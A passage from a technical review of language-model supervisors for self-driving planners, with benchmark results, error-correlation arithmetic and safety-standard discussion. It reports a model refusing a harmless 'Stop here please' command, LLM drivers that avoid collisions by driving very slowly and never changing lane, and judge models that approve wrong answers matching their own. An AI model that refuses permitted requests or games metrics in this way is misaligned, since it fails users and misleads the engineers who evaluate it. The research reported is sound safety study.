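A related risk arises when a fast controller keeps using the model's last answer. In *VLM-UDMC* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model picks which nearby road users the controller should take into account, and the controller works in steps of 0.05 seconds without waiting for the next selection. If the model has classed an oncoming car as harmless and the car then turns across the road, the controller could ignore it until a new answer arrives.

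## Effects on collisions and completed routes

*AutoAgent0* reports the fullest closed-loop test of a supervisor with a language model. One planner's success rate on Fail2Drive rose from 63.4% to 83.4%. The system calls the model when no plan passes a set of rules, not when a scene label appears, so the result is weak evidence about labels as triggers. But the developers also ran the system with parts removed, which helps separate the language model's contribution from the surrounding software's.

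### How AutoAgent0 supervises a planner

In most of the tests, the planner is SparseDriveV2, a network that works from six cameras and proposes many trajectories at once. The supervisor works in four steps:

1. A separate detector with its own camera, lidar and radar builds a list of objects. Where camera and lidar disagree, software can send a marked image to the language model, which answers "keep", "drop" or "uncertain".
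2. A rule-based verifier scores the planner's trajectories against this list.
3. If none passes, the language model looks at front-camera images and picks a recovery manoeuvre from a list of 15, such as waiting, creeping forward, reversing or passing an obstacle on the left.
4. Software generates versions of that manoeuvre with different speeds and distances, and the verifier checks them. If all fail, the model receives the reasons and chooses again, with at most three calls in total. If nothing passes, the car brakes.

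The verifier's score is

$$N \cdot D \cdot P \cdot \frac{5T + 5E + 2L}{12}$$

A plan is rejected if any of the first three factors is 0. $N$ is 0 if the software predicts a collision within a short horizon (at least 1.5 seconds for vehicles and 3 for pedestrians). $D$ is 0 if the plan ends off the road, and $P$ is 0 if the plan fails a time-to-collision check because of a pedestrian. The rest of the score is a weighted average of the time-to-collision check for all road users ($T$), progress ($E$) and lane keeping ($L$). A plan needs 0.43 to pass. A plan that fails the time-to-collision check because of another vehicle can still score 7/12, or 0.58. A plan to stand still can also score 7/12, although a separate rule applies when the car has been blocked for a long time.

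A higher pass mark reduces collisions but leaves more cars stalled. On a sample of 34 routes, raising it from 0.43 to 0.84 eliminated collisions, but the car ran out of time on 12 routes instead of 2, and the success rate fell from 88.2% to 64.7%.

### Results with three planners

| Planner | Success on familiar routes, without → with | Success on altered routes, without → with | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
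| UniAD | 36.3% → 69.0% | 27.6% → 69.0% | 32.0% → 69.0% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 74.0% → 85.7% | 52.7% → 81.0% | 63.4% → 83.4% |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% → 95.3% | 75.0% → 85.3% | 85.0% → 90.3% |

Some of the gain probably comes from better sensing. UniAD and SparseDriveV2 use only cameras, while the supervisor adds lidar and a detector taken from BridgeDrive. Without the supervisor, BridgeDrive completed 85.0% of routes successfully, more than SparseDriveV2 did with it. BridgeDrive's gain of 5.3 points is therefore a better guide to what supervision adds when the planner already has good sensors.

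Even that figure may be too high, because the developers trained two extra detectors for Fail2Drive, one for pedestrians and one for static obstacles, and didn't measure their effect separately. They didn't use these detectors on NavSafe-∞, a photorealistic test with 280 safety-critical scenarios. SparseDriveV2's success rate still rose from 48.8% to 63.6%, so the detectors can't explain all of the gains. The ride became rougher, and the comfort score fell from 93.4 to 76.0.

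SparseDriveV2's largest gain on Fail2Drive was 40 percentage points, on routes that require a change of behaviour, such as going around a construction site. The developers don't report separate results for cut-ins or high speed.

### What the language model contributed

The developers added the parts of the supervisor to SparseDriveV2 one at a time:

| System | Driving score | Success rate | Collisions per route |
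|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 66.5 | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With the rule-based verifier | 69.1 | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With scene re-checking as well | 76.0 | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With model-guided recovery as well | 80.0 | 83.4% | 0.145 |

The rules prevented most of the collisions without any help in choosing a manoeuvre. They also lowered the success rate slightly, because a car that can only brake when its plan fails often gets stuck.

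Scene re-checking then improved both measures. It can use the language model to review doubtful objects, but the developers didn't test it without the model. Across 12 routes, they listed 60 calls to the model for recovery, 17 to check stop signs and 7 to check whether to take over. They listed none for reviewing objects, which suggests that the model played only a small part in the re-checking.

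Model-guided recovery raised the success rate by 9.4 points and nearly tripled the collisions. Over 200 routes, that is about 19 more successes and 19 more collisions. The developers attribute the extra collisions to the car moving past obstacles instead of braking in front of them. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how severe the collisions were, which the developers don't report.

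Collision counts alone can mislead because they leave out impact speed. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), which uses a vision-language model to train a driving system, the method with the fewest collisions had 0.13 per episode, at an average impact speed of 4.59 km/h. Another method had 0.20 per episode, but its average impact speed was 0.69 km/h, meaning the car had almost stopped.

A further comparison in *AutoAgent0* changes only what happens after the verifier has rejected every plan:

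| Response when no plan passes | Success rate | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| Random manoeuvre from the available list | 73.0% | 0.210 |
| Manoeuvre chosen by the language model | 77.0% | 0.125 |
| Model's choice, with a search over speeds and distances | 77.3% | 0.200 |
| The same, with up to three calls but no feedback | 77.3% | 0.125 |
| The same, with up to three calls and reasons for each rejection | 83.4% | 0.145 |

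The second and third rows give the clearest measure of the model's judgement. Its choices led to 40% fewer collisions than random ones and raised the success rate by 4 percentage points, though with 200 routes that increase could be due to chance. Compared with simply braking, the model's choices raised the success rate by 3 points but caused two and a half times as many collisions.

Feedback produced the largest gain, adding 6.1 points over three calls without it. Feedback also removed the rejected type of manoeuvre from the list. A program could do this without a language model by trying a random manoeuvre, removing it if the verifier rejects it, and trying another. The developers didn't test such a version, so it is unclear how much of the 6.1 points requires a language model.

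They did test three models in the full system:

| Language model | Driving score | Success rate | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 78.3 | 80.5% | 0.210 |
| Opus 5 | 80.0 | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.6 | 83.4% | 0.125 |

In one drive, a vehicle blocked the road. Qwen misjudged the vehicle's movement and alternated between creeping and swerving. The car hit something and then ran out of time. Opus reversed to make room and passed on the right. Astra also misjudged the movement at first but waited, which left time to correct the mistake.

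Better object detection would help more than a stronger model. The success rate rose to 90.3% when the system received a perfect object list from the simulator, with Opus still choosing the manoeuvres.

### The simulator waited for the model

The simulator paused traffic during each recovery call. The median call took 4.18 seconds, long enough for a car travelling at 30 km/h to cover 35 metres.

The 12 routes contained about 10 minutes of simulated driving and 60 recovery calls, or about one every 10 seconds. If each call took the median time, the pauses added up to more than 4 minutes. The rest of the system was also too slow for real driving on this hardware. The planner took a median of 0.40 seconds to produce its trajectories, but the controller acts every 0.05 seconds.

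The developers acknowledge that their results don't show that the system would protect the car during an equivalent delay on the road. The delay matters least when the car is already stopped behind an obstacle, which is also when recovery manoeuvres are most useful. If a hazard developed within 4 seconds, the car would have to brake as soon as the verifier rejected the plan. It would then behave like the version without model-guided recovery, which had fewer collisions but also completed fewer routes.

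### Other supervisors on the same routes

The developers also put six other supervisors around SparseDriveV2 and ran each once on 160 Fail2Drive routes:

| Supervisor | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 63.8% |
| RSS | 69.5 | 55.6% |
| Predictive controller, speed only | 67.7 | 48.8% |
| Predictive controller, speed and steering | 62.7 | 56.3% |
| Planner uncertainty | 67.6 | 46.3% |
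| AESOP, adapted | 51.0 | 48.8% |
| AESOP with AutoAgent0's manoeuvres | 62.6 | 61.3% |
| AutoAgent0 | 80.7 | 83.8% |

All six lowered the success rate, including the three that raised the driving score slightly. The developers don't give collision counts for this comparison.

AESOP had the lowest driving score, but the test didn't fairly evaluate its central idea, which is to keep several escape routes open while a slow model runs. The adapted version let the model choose between normal driving and places to stop, but many Fail2Drive routes can't be completed without going around something. Giving AESOP the same manoeuvres as AutoAgent0 raised its success rate by 12.5 points, which supports this explanation.

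The rules for replacing a plan also differed. AutoAgent0 discards any plan that scores below the pass mark. The other six replaced the planner's trajectory only if a correction scored higher, and the score rewards progress. A plan to stop scores at most 0.58, no more than a fast plan that fails the time-to-collision check because of another vehicle. In one drive with animals crossing the road, RSS's braking correction scored lower than the planner's trajectory and was not used, and the car had a collision.

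Time limits favoured AutoAgent0 as well. Traffic stood still while its model ran, whereas AESOP's model had 1 second of simulated time to respond before the car braked. Simulating 1 second took about 15 seconds of real time in the developers' timing runs, so this limit was less strict than it sounds. AESOP also used the small Qwen model instead of Opus, but this probably explains little of the gap, because AutoAgent0 reached 80.5% with a similar Qwen model.

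### Avoiding collisions by driving slowly

A language model can also reduce collisions just by slowing the car down. Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, had two models drive on simulated motorways rather than act as supervisors. Each model received the car's speed and the time to collision in three lanes, and chose between changing lane, speeding up, slowing down and doing nothing. For comparison, the researchers trained a small network by reinforcement learning.

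The speed score below is 0 for an average of 20 m/s and 1 for 30 m/s. Each result covers 100 drives.

| Driver | Motorway: no collision | Speed score | Fast-running version: no collision | Speed score | Merging: no collision | Speed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 89% | 0.68 | 79% | 0.64 | 73% | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 0.23 | 72% | 0.26 | 31% | 0.56 |
| Gemma3-12B | 91% | 0.07 | 94% | 0.05 | 75% | 0.14 |

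The "fast-running" version is a simplified simulation that needs less computing. Gemma averaged about 20.5 m/s while achieving its 94% there, compared with 26.4 m/s for the trained network. Gemma never changed lane in any of the three settings, even though the prompt asked for about 30 m/s when safe and allowed lane changes for safety. In one example, both models slowed down instead of moving over when the time to collision was 1 second in the car's own lane and 4 seconds in the lane to the right.

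Anvar and colleagues point out that slow driving exploits a weakness of the simulator, because faster vehicles pull away and soon leave the slow car on an empty road. They didn't compare the language model with a simple program that always drives at 20 m/s. If such a program also finished 94% of its drives without a collision, the language model would have contributed only a low speed. A label-triggered supervisor has the same problem, because each "unsafe" verdict slows the car whether or not the verdict is right.

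### Three other ways to use language

*Vision and Language* tests three uses of language in driving, but the car cannot respond to its own mistakes in these tests. The first use is a hazard alarm that could serve as a trigger for calling the supervisor. It uses CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a phrase, to compare each camera frame with descriptions of seven kinds of hazard.

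| Alarm rule | Hazard videos with an alarm | Normal videos without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the seven categories matches | 96% | 34% |
| Any category or a general "hazard" phrase matches | 99% | 34% |
| The general phrase and at least one category match | 92% | 70% |

Even the strictest rule raised a false alarm in 30% of normal videos. An alarm at any point in a hazard video counted as a detection, so the high rates in the middle column don't show that the warnings came at the right moment. Rewording "road work ahead" as "construction zone" and changing the phrase for a normal road nearly halved the accuracy score for roadworks.

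The second experiment fed numerical summaries of the scene from CLIP and an image model directly into a planner. The planner's average error compared with the recorded route rose by 42% over a 3-second horizon and 30% over a 5-second horizon. Human-based ratings of the trajectories also fell in every listed category, including cut-ins (from 7.42 to 6.95). Adding scene information that lacks precise positions can therefore make a planner worse.

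In one test, a driving model received instructions such as "Stop at the curb on the right side". The average error fell by almost 99%, but nearly all of that drop came from about 20 scenes in which the model had produced absurd trajectories. Without those scenes, the best instruction for each scene reduced the error by 5.1%, while an average instruction increased it by about 2%.

People wrote the instructions after watching what the recorded car did, so the text already contained part of the answer. A live supervisor would have to work out the right action first. Still, the experiment suggests that a simple, correct instruction can prevent extreme planning errors.

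### Evidence from real vehicles

The best-known system to reach a real car is DriveVLM-Dual, built by Tsinghua University and the carmaker Li Auto. *DriveVLM* (Tian, Gu and colleagues, 2024) describes a slow vision-language model that proposes a trajectory and a fast planner that refines it. The model advises the planner but doesn't judge its output, and no scene label triggers the model.

On nuScenes, a set of recorded city drives, adding the vision-language model to a planner called VAD reduced the collision rate from 0.14% to 0.10%. With the planner UniAD, the rate fell from 0.31% to 0.20%. Software counted a collision when a trajectory planned for the next 3 seconds would have overlapped with a road user in the recording, and those road users couldn't react. The vision-language model alone had a rate of 0.27%, worse than VAD alone.

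Tian and colleagues also installed the system on a production vehicle with two onboard processors, one for the fast driving system and one for the language model. The language model took 410 milliseconds on average. They present a video as evidence that the system works on the road, but they don't report crash or takeover rates or compare the car with and without the model.

Other real-vehicle tests have avoided putting anyone at risk, which limits what they can measure. In *DrivingBench*, the Corolla had no collisions, but it stayed below 3 m/s and a safety driver was ready to brake.

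*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers pulled a child-sized dummy from behind a parked vehicle into the path of a van driven by a rule-based program. They later compared what several driving models would have done with the same images. One model had a perfect collision-free rate because it planned to stay almost still, even when there was no dummy, so the researchers rightly call that score uninformative.

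Zhang and colleagues tested GuardAD with a person driving a laboratory vehicle linked to CARLA. A simulated pedestrian ran into the lane, and the driver hit the pedestrian in 7 of 20 trials. The language model did not control the vehicle, with or without GuardAD. The researchers counted it as avoiding a collision if it issued a stop command at any point in the last 2.5 seconds, even if the car could no longer have stopped. By this measure, the model would have hit the pedestrian in 13 trials without GuardAD and 8 with it.

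None of these studies reports crash outcomes from public roads. Whether a language-model supervisor reduces real crashes is still unknown.

### The closest tests of a scene trigger

No published study appears to test a label-triggered supervisor directly. The speed gate tested by Ling and colleagues had no separate supervisor, and the monitor tested by Marques and colleagues had no effect on the car.

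*Event-Adaptive Motion Planning with Distilled Vision-Language Model in Safety-Critical Situations* (Huang, You and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for logistics robots that calls a model during events such as sudden cut-ins. A small vision-language model processes the three latest camera frames up to three times a second and reports whether something unusual is happening. If enough recent reports agree, a second model picks a strategy, such as yielding or overtaking. The strategy changes the settings of a conventional controller, including its safety distance. The controller keeps its old settings until the second model returns a strategy.

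Huang and colleagues tested this approach in CARLA against a controller with no language model, a system that calls a model at fixed intervals, and one that calls a model only for unknown objects. They report larger safety margins than all three. But their second model is an adviser, and a language model also triggers the calls to it. None of the comparisons keeps the trigger and replaces the second model with a fixed slowdown, so they can't show whether that model's choice of strategy mattered.

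Patronus, whose motion categories work much like scene labels, shows that little of a model's output may affect how the car moves. Pal examined 36 simulated drives totalling 33 minutes. The car followed its default option in 91% of control steps and stood still in about half of them. It spent 23% of the steps waiting for the model to suggest a way out of a deadlock, and only three of eight such requests led to a manoeuvre.

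Patronus also has a check that can veto the model's emergency requests, but it was never used because other software had already converted the model's braking and swerving requests into ordinary menu options. Four drives included a collision. Pal has planned but not run a comparison with the same system without the language model, so the audit can't show whether the model made collisions more or less likely.

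### A test that could settle the question

A decisive test would compare four versions of the same car. The planner, label software, routes and starting traffic would be identical, and only the response to a label would differ:

| Response to a label | What it controls for |
|---|---|
| Nothing | How the planner performs alone |
| A fixed slowdown | Whether the label is enough without a model |
| A random verdict | Whether intervening at these moments helps regardless of judgement |
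| The language model's verdict | The design itself |

The random version of the supervisor should return "unsafe" as often as the model does and with the same delays. Engineers could take the model's verdicts from a trial run and shuffle them among scenes with the same label. If the original verdicts produce no better results than the shuffled ones, the model's assessment of the plan has no practical value, even if the car has fewer collisions than it would without a supervisor.

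*Commit2Drive* (2026) compared the written decisions and planned trajectories of two driving models with those of an expert. MindDrive's written speed decision matched the expert's in 33% of frames, while its trajectory matched in 71%. For yielding, ORION's written decision matched in 49% and its trajectory in 80%. A supervisor with similar weaknesses could replace a good plan because of a bad verdict. The study also forced SimLingo's written decision to particular values to see whether the trajectory followed, which is a useful precedent for planting random verdicts.

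The fixed slowdown can start as soon as the label appears because it doesn't wait for a model, but it would also affect every labelled scene, including harmless ones. Engineers should therefore test several strengths of slowdown, including one that gives the car the same average speed as the language-model version. If the language-model version still has fewer collisions at that speed, slower driving can't explain the difference.

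The labels must come from software that uses only past and present frames. After the first intervention, the four drives will diverge and later labels may appear at different times, so a fair comparison uses whole drives. Ling and colleagues ran each route repeatedly with and without language, which is a good template.

In a simulated test, traffic must keep moving while the model works. The simulation also needs drivers behind the car who sometimes react late, because otherwise needless braking will look harmless. The test should record impact speeds, travel times and completed routes as well as collisions. It should also separate ordinary cut-ins, which distance rules already handle well, from those where the images show something the distance measurements miss, such as roadworks beyond the vehicle cutting in.

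If 10% of drives with a fixed slowdown ended in a collision and 7% of drives with the language model did, the test would need about 1,350 drives per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. That is roughly seven drives on each of Fail2Drive's 200 routes, or about 5,600 drives for four versions. An average route took 15.9 minutes with AutoAgent0, so the full test would take about 1,500 hours of simulation, or eight days with eight drives running in parallel. Repeated drives on one route resemble each other, so adding new routes would be better than adding repeats.

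## Independence from the planner and the safety case

A supervisor can prevent a crash only when the planner is wrong, so its accuracy on the planner's mistakes matters more than its overall accuracy. If the two tend to miss the same hazards, the supervisor could do well in tests and still add little safety.

### The arithmetic of shared misses

Suppose the planner and the supervisor each miss 1 hazard in 100. If their misses are independent, both miss the same hazard in 0.01 × 0.01 of cases, or 1 in 10,000. A common-cause failure is one in which a single cause, such as a dirty camera, makes several components fail together. If p is the miss rate of each component and a share β of its misses has a common cause, the rate at which both miss is

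$$\beta p + \left[(1-\beta)\,p\right]^2$$

The first term covers the hazards that both miss for the shared reason, and the second covers those that both miss by coincidence. With a β of 0.1, the sum is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 1 in 1,000.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both miss | Planner's misses that the supervisor catches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 98% |
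| 10% | 1 in 925 | 89% |
| 50% | 1 in 199 | 50% |
| All | 1 in 100 | None |

The last column corresponds to d in the first section's formula, the share of planner failures that the model flags. A supervisor that catches 99% of hazards in a general test would catch only 89% of the planner's misses if a tenth of those misses had a cause that also made the supervisor fail. Even a supervisor with no other misses would only improve the joint miss rate from 1 in 925 to 1 in 1,000, so engineers have to remove the shared cause to do better.

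### Shared cameras, object lists and labels

Glare from low sun can impair the planner and the supervisor at the same time if both use the same cameras. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on images with simulated glare, fog, motion blur and lens obstructions. Glare lowered the accuracy of four of the five on questions about objects and their positions. Accuracy fell from 42.1% to 29.5% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 50.0% to 45.1% for the driving model Alpamayo 1.5.

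The corruptions didn't affect all the models equally, though. Lens obstructions lowered Alpamayo's score by 6.4 points but made no real difference to LLaVA-OneVision's. On questions from French driving theory tests, no corruption changed any model's accuracy by more than 2.2 points. These averages also don't show whether the models failed on the same images, which determines β.

A shared object list is a more direct problem. Bansal and colleagues represent driving software as a graph in which faults can pass along each connection. Their safety layer checks a learned obstacle detector. They prove that the safety guarantee is lost if the safety layer also takes input from a stage that feeds the detector, because one fault can then corrupt both. When that earlier stage and the detector are both faulty, the probability of a dangerous outcome rises from zero to $f_1 f_3$, where $f_1$ is the chance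 that the detector's fault reaches the planner and $f_3$ is the chance that the earlier stage's fault reaches the safety layer. If these were 0.8 and 0.5, the dangerous outcome would follow in 40% of such cases.

A supervisor that reads the planner's object list also depends on the planner's object detection. *AutoAgent0* avoids this by using a separate detector, but still identifies perception as the main remaining bottleneck. Bansal and colleagues, however, let their safety layer use the learned system's lane markings, because lane detection and obstacle detection are independent of each other in their system.

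Scene labels add another shared cause of failure for the planner and the supervisor. One tracking error can mislead the planner and also keep the supervisor from being called, as with the undetected motorcycle in the second section.

### Different language models, similar mistakes

Buying the supervisor from a different company than the planner doesn't guarantee independent errors, because language models learn from similar data. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On another set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from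 different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve.

Kim and colleagues used some language models to grade others. The graders overrated models weaker than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. A supervisor could likewise approve a bad plan because it would make the same mistake, particularly if the planner is also a language model.

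*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to measuring how often two models fail together than agreement between wrong answers does, because it compares the size and direction of errors in forecasts. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Adding more supervisors may not solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote often didn't select its answer.

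None of these tests involved driving, but driving models also have weaknesses in common. All six models tested by Gangisetty and colleagues were less accurate on rainy scenes than on night scenes, by 12 to 24 percentage points, though the questions about rainy scenes may have been harder. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) found that several small models have similar bottlenecks and that their internal representation of an object quickly gets worse with distance. This is a serious weakness for a slow supervisor, because distant hazards leave it the most time to answer.

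A planner can also learn a language model's mistakes without running one in the car. If a large teacher model supplied the planner's training labels, a supervisor from the same model family may repeat the teacher's errors.

### Explanations and trajectories that change together

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested how degraded images affect Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter driving model that writes an explanation and plans a trajectory for the next 6.4 seconds. They altered images from 1,996 recorded scenes in eight ways: four levels of noise, two of fog, and one each of darkness and excess brightness. They compared the model's output for each altered version with its output for the clean images.

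The explanation changed in 34% of the 15,968 comparisons. The trajectory deviated from the original by an average of 21.8 metres when the explanation changed and 4.1 metres when it stayed the same. This measure appears to combine the deviations at all 64 points of the trajectory, in which case 21.8 metres corresponds to a typical distance of about 2.7 metres at each point. In one example, the explanation changed from keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead to no road user needing attention. The wording was just as certain with degraded images as with clean ones.

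Priyadershi and Frtunikj also treated a changed explanation as an alarm. It detected 65% of deviations above 5 metres and gave false alarms in 10% of the other cases. In the remaining 35% of large deviations, the explanation was identical word for word, so a supervisor that read only the explanation could not have detected them. The alarm couldn't run in a car in this form, because there would be no clean image for comparison.

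The link between explanation and trajectory is a correlation within one network, and it comes partly from training. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to improve the consistency between the model's reasoning and actions by 37%. Higher consistency doesn't mean the reasoning controls the car. In *VLADriveBench*, inserting different reasoning had three to five times less effect on R1's planned driving than on version 1.5's. Even version 1.5's trajectory sometimes doesn't match its reasoning. In an example from *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), a changed image made it write "nudge left" instead of "nudge right", but the trajectory stayed about the same.

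The study shows that bad images can disturb a plan and its explanation together, which is a reason not to count a planner's own explanation as a second opinion. Priyadershi and Frtunikj didn't test a separate supervisor. One trained differently from the planner might fail on different frames, even with the same cameras. To find out, researchers could give both systems the same degraded frames and compare the supervisor's miss rate on the planner's failures with its miss rate overall. In the example with a tenth of misses in common, those rates would be 11% and 1%.

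### Safety cases and three standards

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in particular conditions. A carmaker that claims the supervisor reduces risk has to support that claim in its safety case. Three standards affect what support the claim needs.

ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. It grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers can split a strict requirement between two redundant components and develop each to a lower grade, for example by turning a D requirement into two B requirements. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that the components must be sufficiently independent, and that otherwise each keeps the original grade. Engineers also have to look for dependent failures,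 including those where one cause makes both components fail or a failure in one spreads to the other. A planner and supervisor that use the same cameras and object list would have difficulty meeting the independence condition.

But a language model can miss a hazard without any malfunction, and the part of the standard that covers these analyses excludes performance in normal operation (ISO, 2018). Such misses fall under ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but isn't good enough for the situation, as when a camera-based detector misses an object in fog. Crediting a supervisor under ISO 21448 would require evidence that it recognises the relevant hazards, answers in time and doesn't cause new hazards through false alarms.

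UL 4600 covers the safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision, but doesn't prescribe a technology or a pass mark. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* describes it as a standard for the quality of the argument, not a test. Developers must address a long list of topics and keep checking after release that the assumptions in the safety case still hold. For a label-triggered supervisor, these assumptions would include the trigger's coverage, the miss rate on planner failures, the false alarm rate and the slowest response times.

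### "I'm Sorry Driver"

In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) at the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover tried to build part of such a safety case. They studied Talk2Drive, an open-source system that uses a language model to turn a driver's spoken commands into vehicle actions. The model doesn't supervise a planner, but a supervisor could also fail in some of the ways it failed.

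Feakins and colleagues set out their argument as a diagram that breaks a main claim into smaller claims and links them to evidence. The main claim is that the language-model feature is safe within the vehicle as a whole. They examine one hazard, delayed steering, and two possible causes:

- **Value misalignment**, meaning behaviour that doesn't match human values or the system's intended purpose. To rule this out, the carmaker must choose a suitable model, evaluate it and add safeguards.
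- **Latency.** The carmaker must show that the model, the computing hardware and continued testing keep the delay within limits.

They conclude that neither branch is complete. For misalignment, they draw on ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, which suggests stating the desired values explicitly. In practice, this can mean telling the model in plain text how to behave. Some researchers have objected that this trusts a possibly misaligned model to guard against its own misalignment. It is also unclear how a separate safety monitor would work.

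For the experiment, a person spoke 30 commands into a laptop for each of four models. Ten commands concerned motorways, ten junctions and ten parking. Speech recognition software transcribed each command, and the model chose one of several prepared actions. Feakins and colleagues compared the choices with those of Talk2Drive's simple keyword rules:

| Model | Same action as the rules | Average total delay | Longest total delay |
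|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17 of 30 | 1.8 s | 4.6 s |
| GPT-5.2 | 21 of 30 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 of 30 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 19 of 30 | 17.5 s (model only) | 105.1 s |

A car moving at 30 metres per second would travel more than 3 kilometres during Gemini's longest delay. Feakins and colleagues attribute the long delays to written reasoning and consider models that reason this way unsuitable for real-time control. They abandoned a test of Gemini 3 Pro because it was too slow.

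When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it couldn't assist with the request, while the other three models chose to stop. A supervisor that refused would give no verdict. A description of an imminent crash might resemble a harmful request closely enough to trigger a refusal.

Some models also chose the wrong kind of action. The speech software passed Claude an empty transcript of a request to slow down and move to the right lane, but Claude still chose a lane change to the left. When the driver said the vehicle in front was weird, three models changed lane and one adjusted the speed.

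The models can agree with the keyword rules and still be wrong. For "Please speed up", the rules and all four models selected a lane change to the left. If that was a mistake, a majority vote would have confirmed it.

Feakins and colleagues present their results as proof that such failures can happen, not as an estimate of how often they do. One refusal in 30 commands is compatible with a true rate from 0.1% to 17%. Even the models that never refused could have a refusal rate of nearly 10%. The speech errors wouldn't affect a supervisor that receives its input from software, and newer models have replaced all four models. A carmaker would still have to test the newer models for refusals and slow answers.

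### Credit for the supervisor, or none

A carmaker could leave the language model out of its safety claims. The planner, distance rules and fallback would then have to meet the safety target on their own, and any accidents the model prevents would be additional. This fits the Simplex principle of relying on simple, verifiable parts. Mobileye takes a similar position in *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026), keeping generative models out of "the safety loop". NVIDIA's driving software pairs Alpamayo with a separate perception and planning system that is certified for safety.

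Even if a carmaker claims no safety benefit from the supervisor, it still has to show that the supervisor can't make the car more dangerous. If the supervisor can only request gentle braking, engineers can analyse the worst effects of a wrong verdict without knowing how often the supervisor is wrong. If it can order an emergency stop, they need to know the false alarm rate. The carmaker also mustn't come to rely on the supervisor for safety, for example by raising the permitted speed because the supervisor seems to work.

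The alternative is to claim that the supervisor reduces risk and prove it. To show with 95% confidence that the supervisor misses fewer than 1 in 100 planner failures, engineers would need 299 independent failures with no misses, or 473 with one miss. If the planner failed once every 100,000 kilometres, collecting 299 failures would take about 30 million kilometres. A fleet could gather this evidence by recording the supervisor's verdicts without acting on them, but someone would have to establish which plans were unsafe. Simulation is faster, but its evidence is valid only if the simulated failures resemble those on the road.

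Calibrated verdicts, such as those of Marques and colleagues, can help set a miss rate, but the guarantee weakens when conditions change. *CUBICS* (2026) notes that runtime monitors usually report whether a limit has been broken, not how likely a failure is. Safety engineers need that probability to calculate how much risk the supervisor removes.

The safety credit for the supervisor might also be small. In the first section's example, even a perfect language model would prevent only 30% of planner failures. Proving that the model's verdicts are 99% reliable therefore wouldn't justify claiming that the whole supervisor makes the car 100 times safer.

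### Updates and remote hosting

Evidence for one version of a language model doesn't automatically apply to the next. Feakins and colleagues note that carmakers have little control over how AI companies train general-purpose models, and that even training on apparently harmless data can have unexpected effects. A new version might detect more hazards but refuse more requests, write longer answers or need a different alarm threshold. If the safety case relies on the supervisor, the carmaker has to repeat the relevant tests and update the case when the model changes.

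A new planner may also fail on different hazards, including more of those that the supervisor misses. The supervisor would then be less useful in the car even though its overall accuracy had not changed, so engineers should test the two together again whenever the planner changes.

Remote hosting makes changes to the supervisor harder to control. The provider may alter the model, its safety filters or its servers without the carmaker's approval, or withdraw the model. An outage could disable the supervisor in every car in a fleet at once. A contract can require a fixed version and advance notice of changes, but a car can still lose its connection to the supervisor, for example in a tunnel.

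A model stored in the car avoids most of these problems, because the carmaker decides when to replace it. However, the car's limited computing power may require a smaller model, and test results from a larger remote model wouldn't apply to it. Losing the connection to a remote model removes only an extra check, unless the safety case relies on that model. In that case, the car needs to detect the loss and respond, for example by driving more slowly or leaving the motorway.
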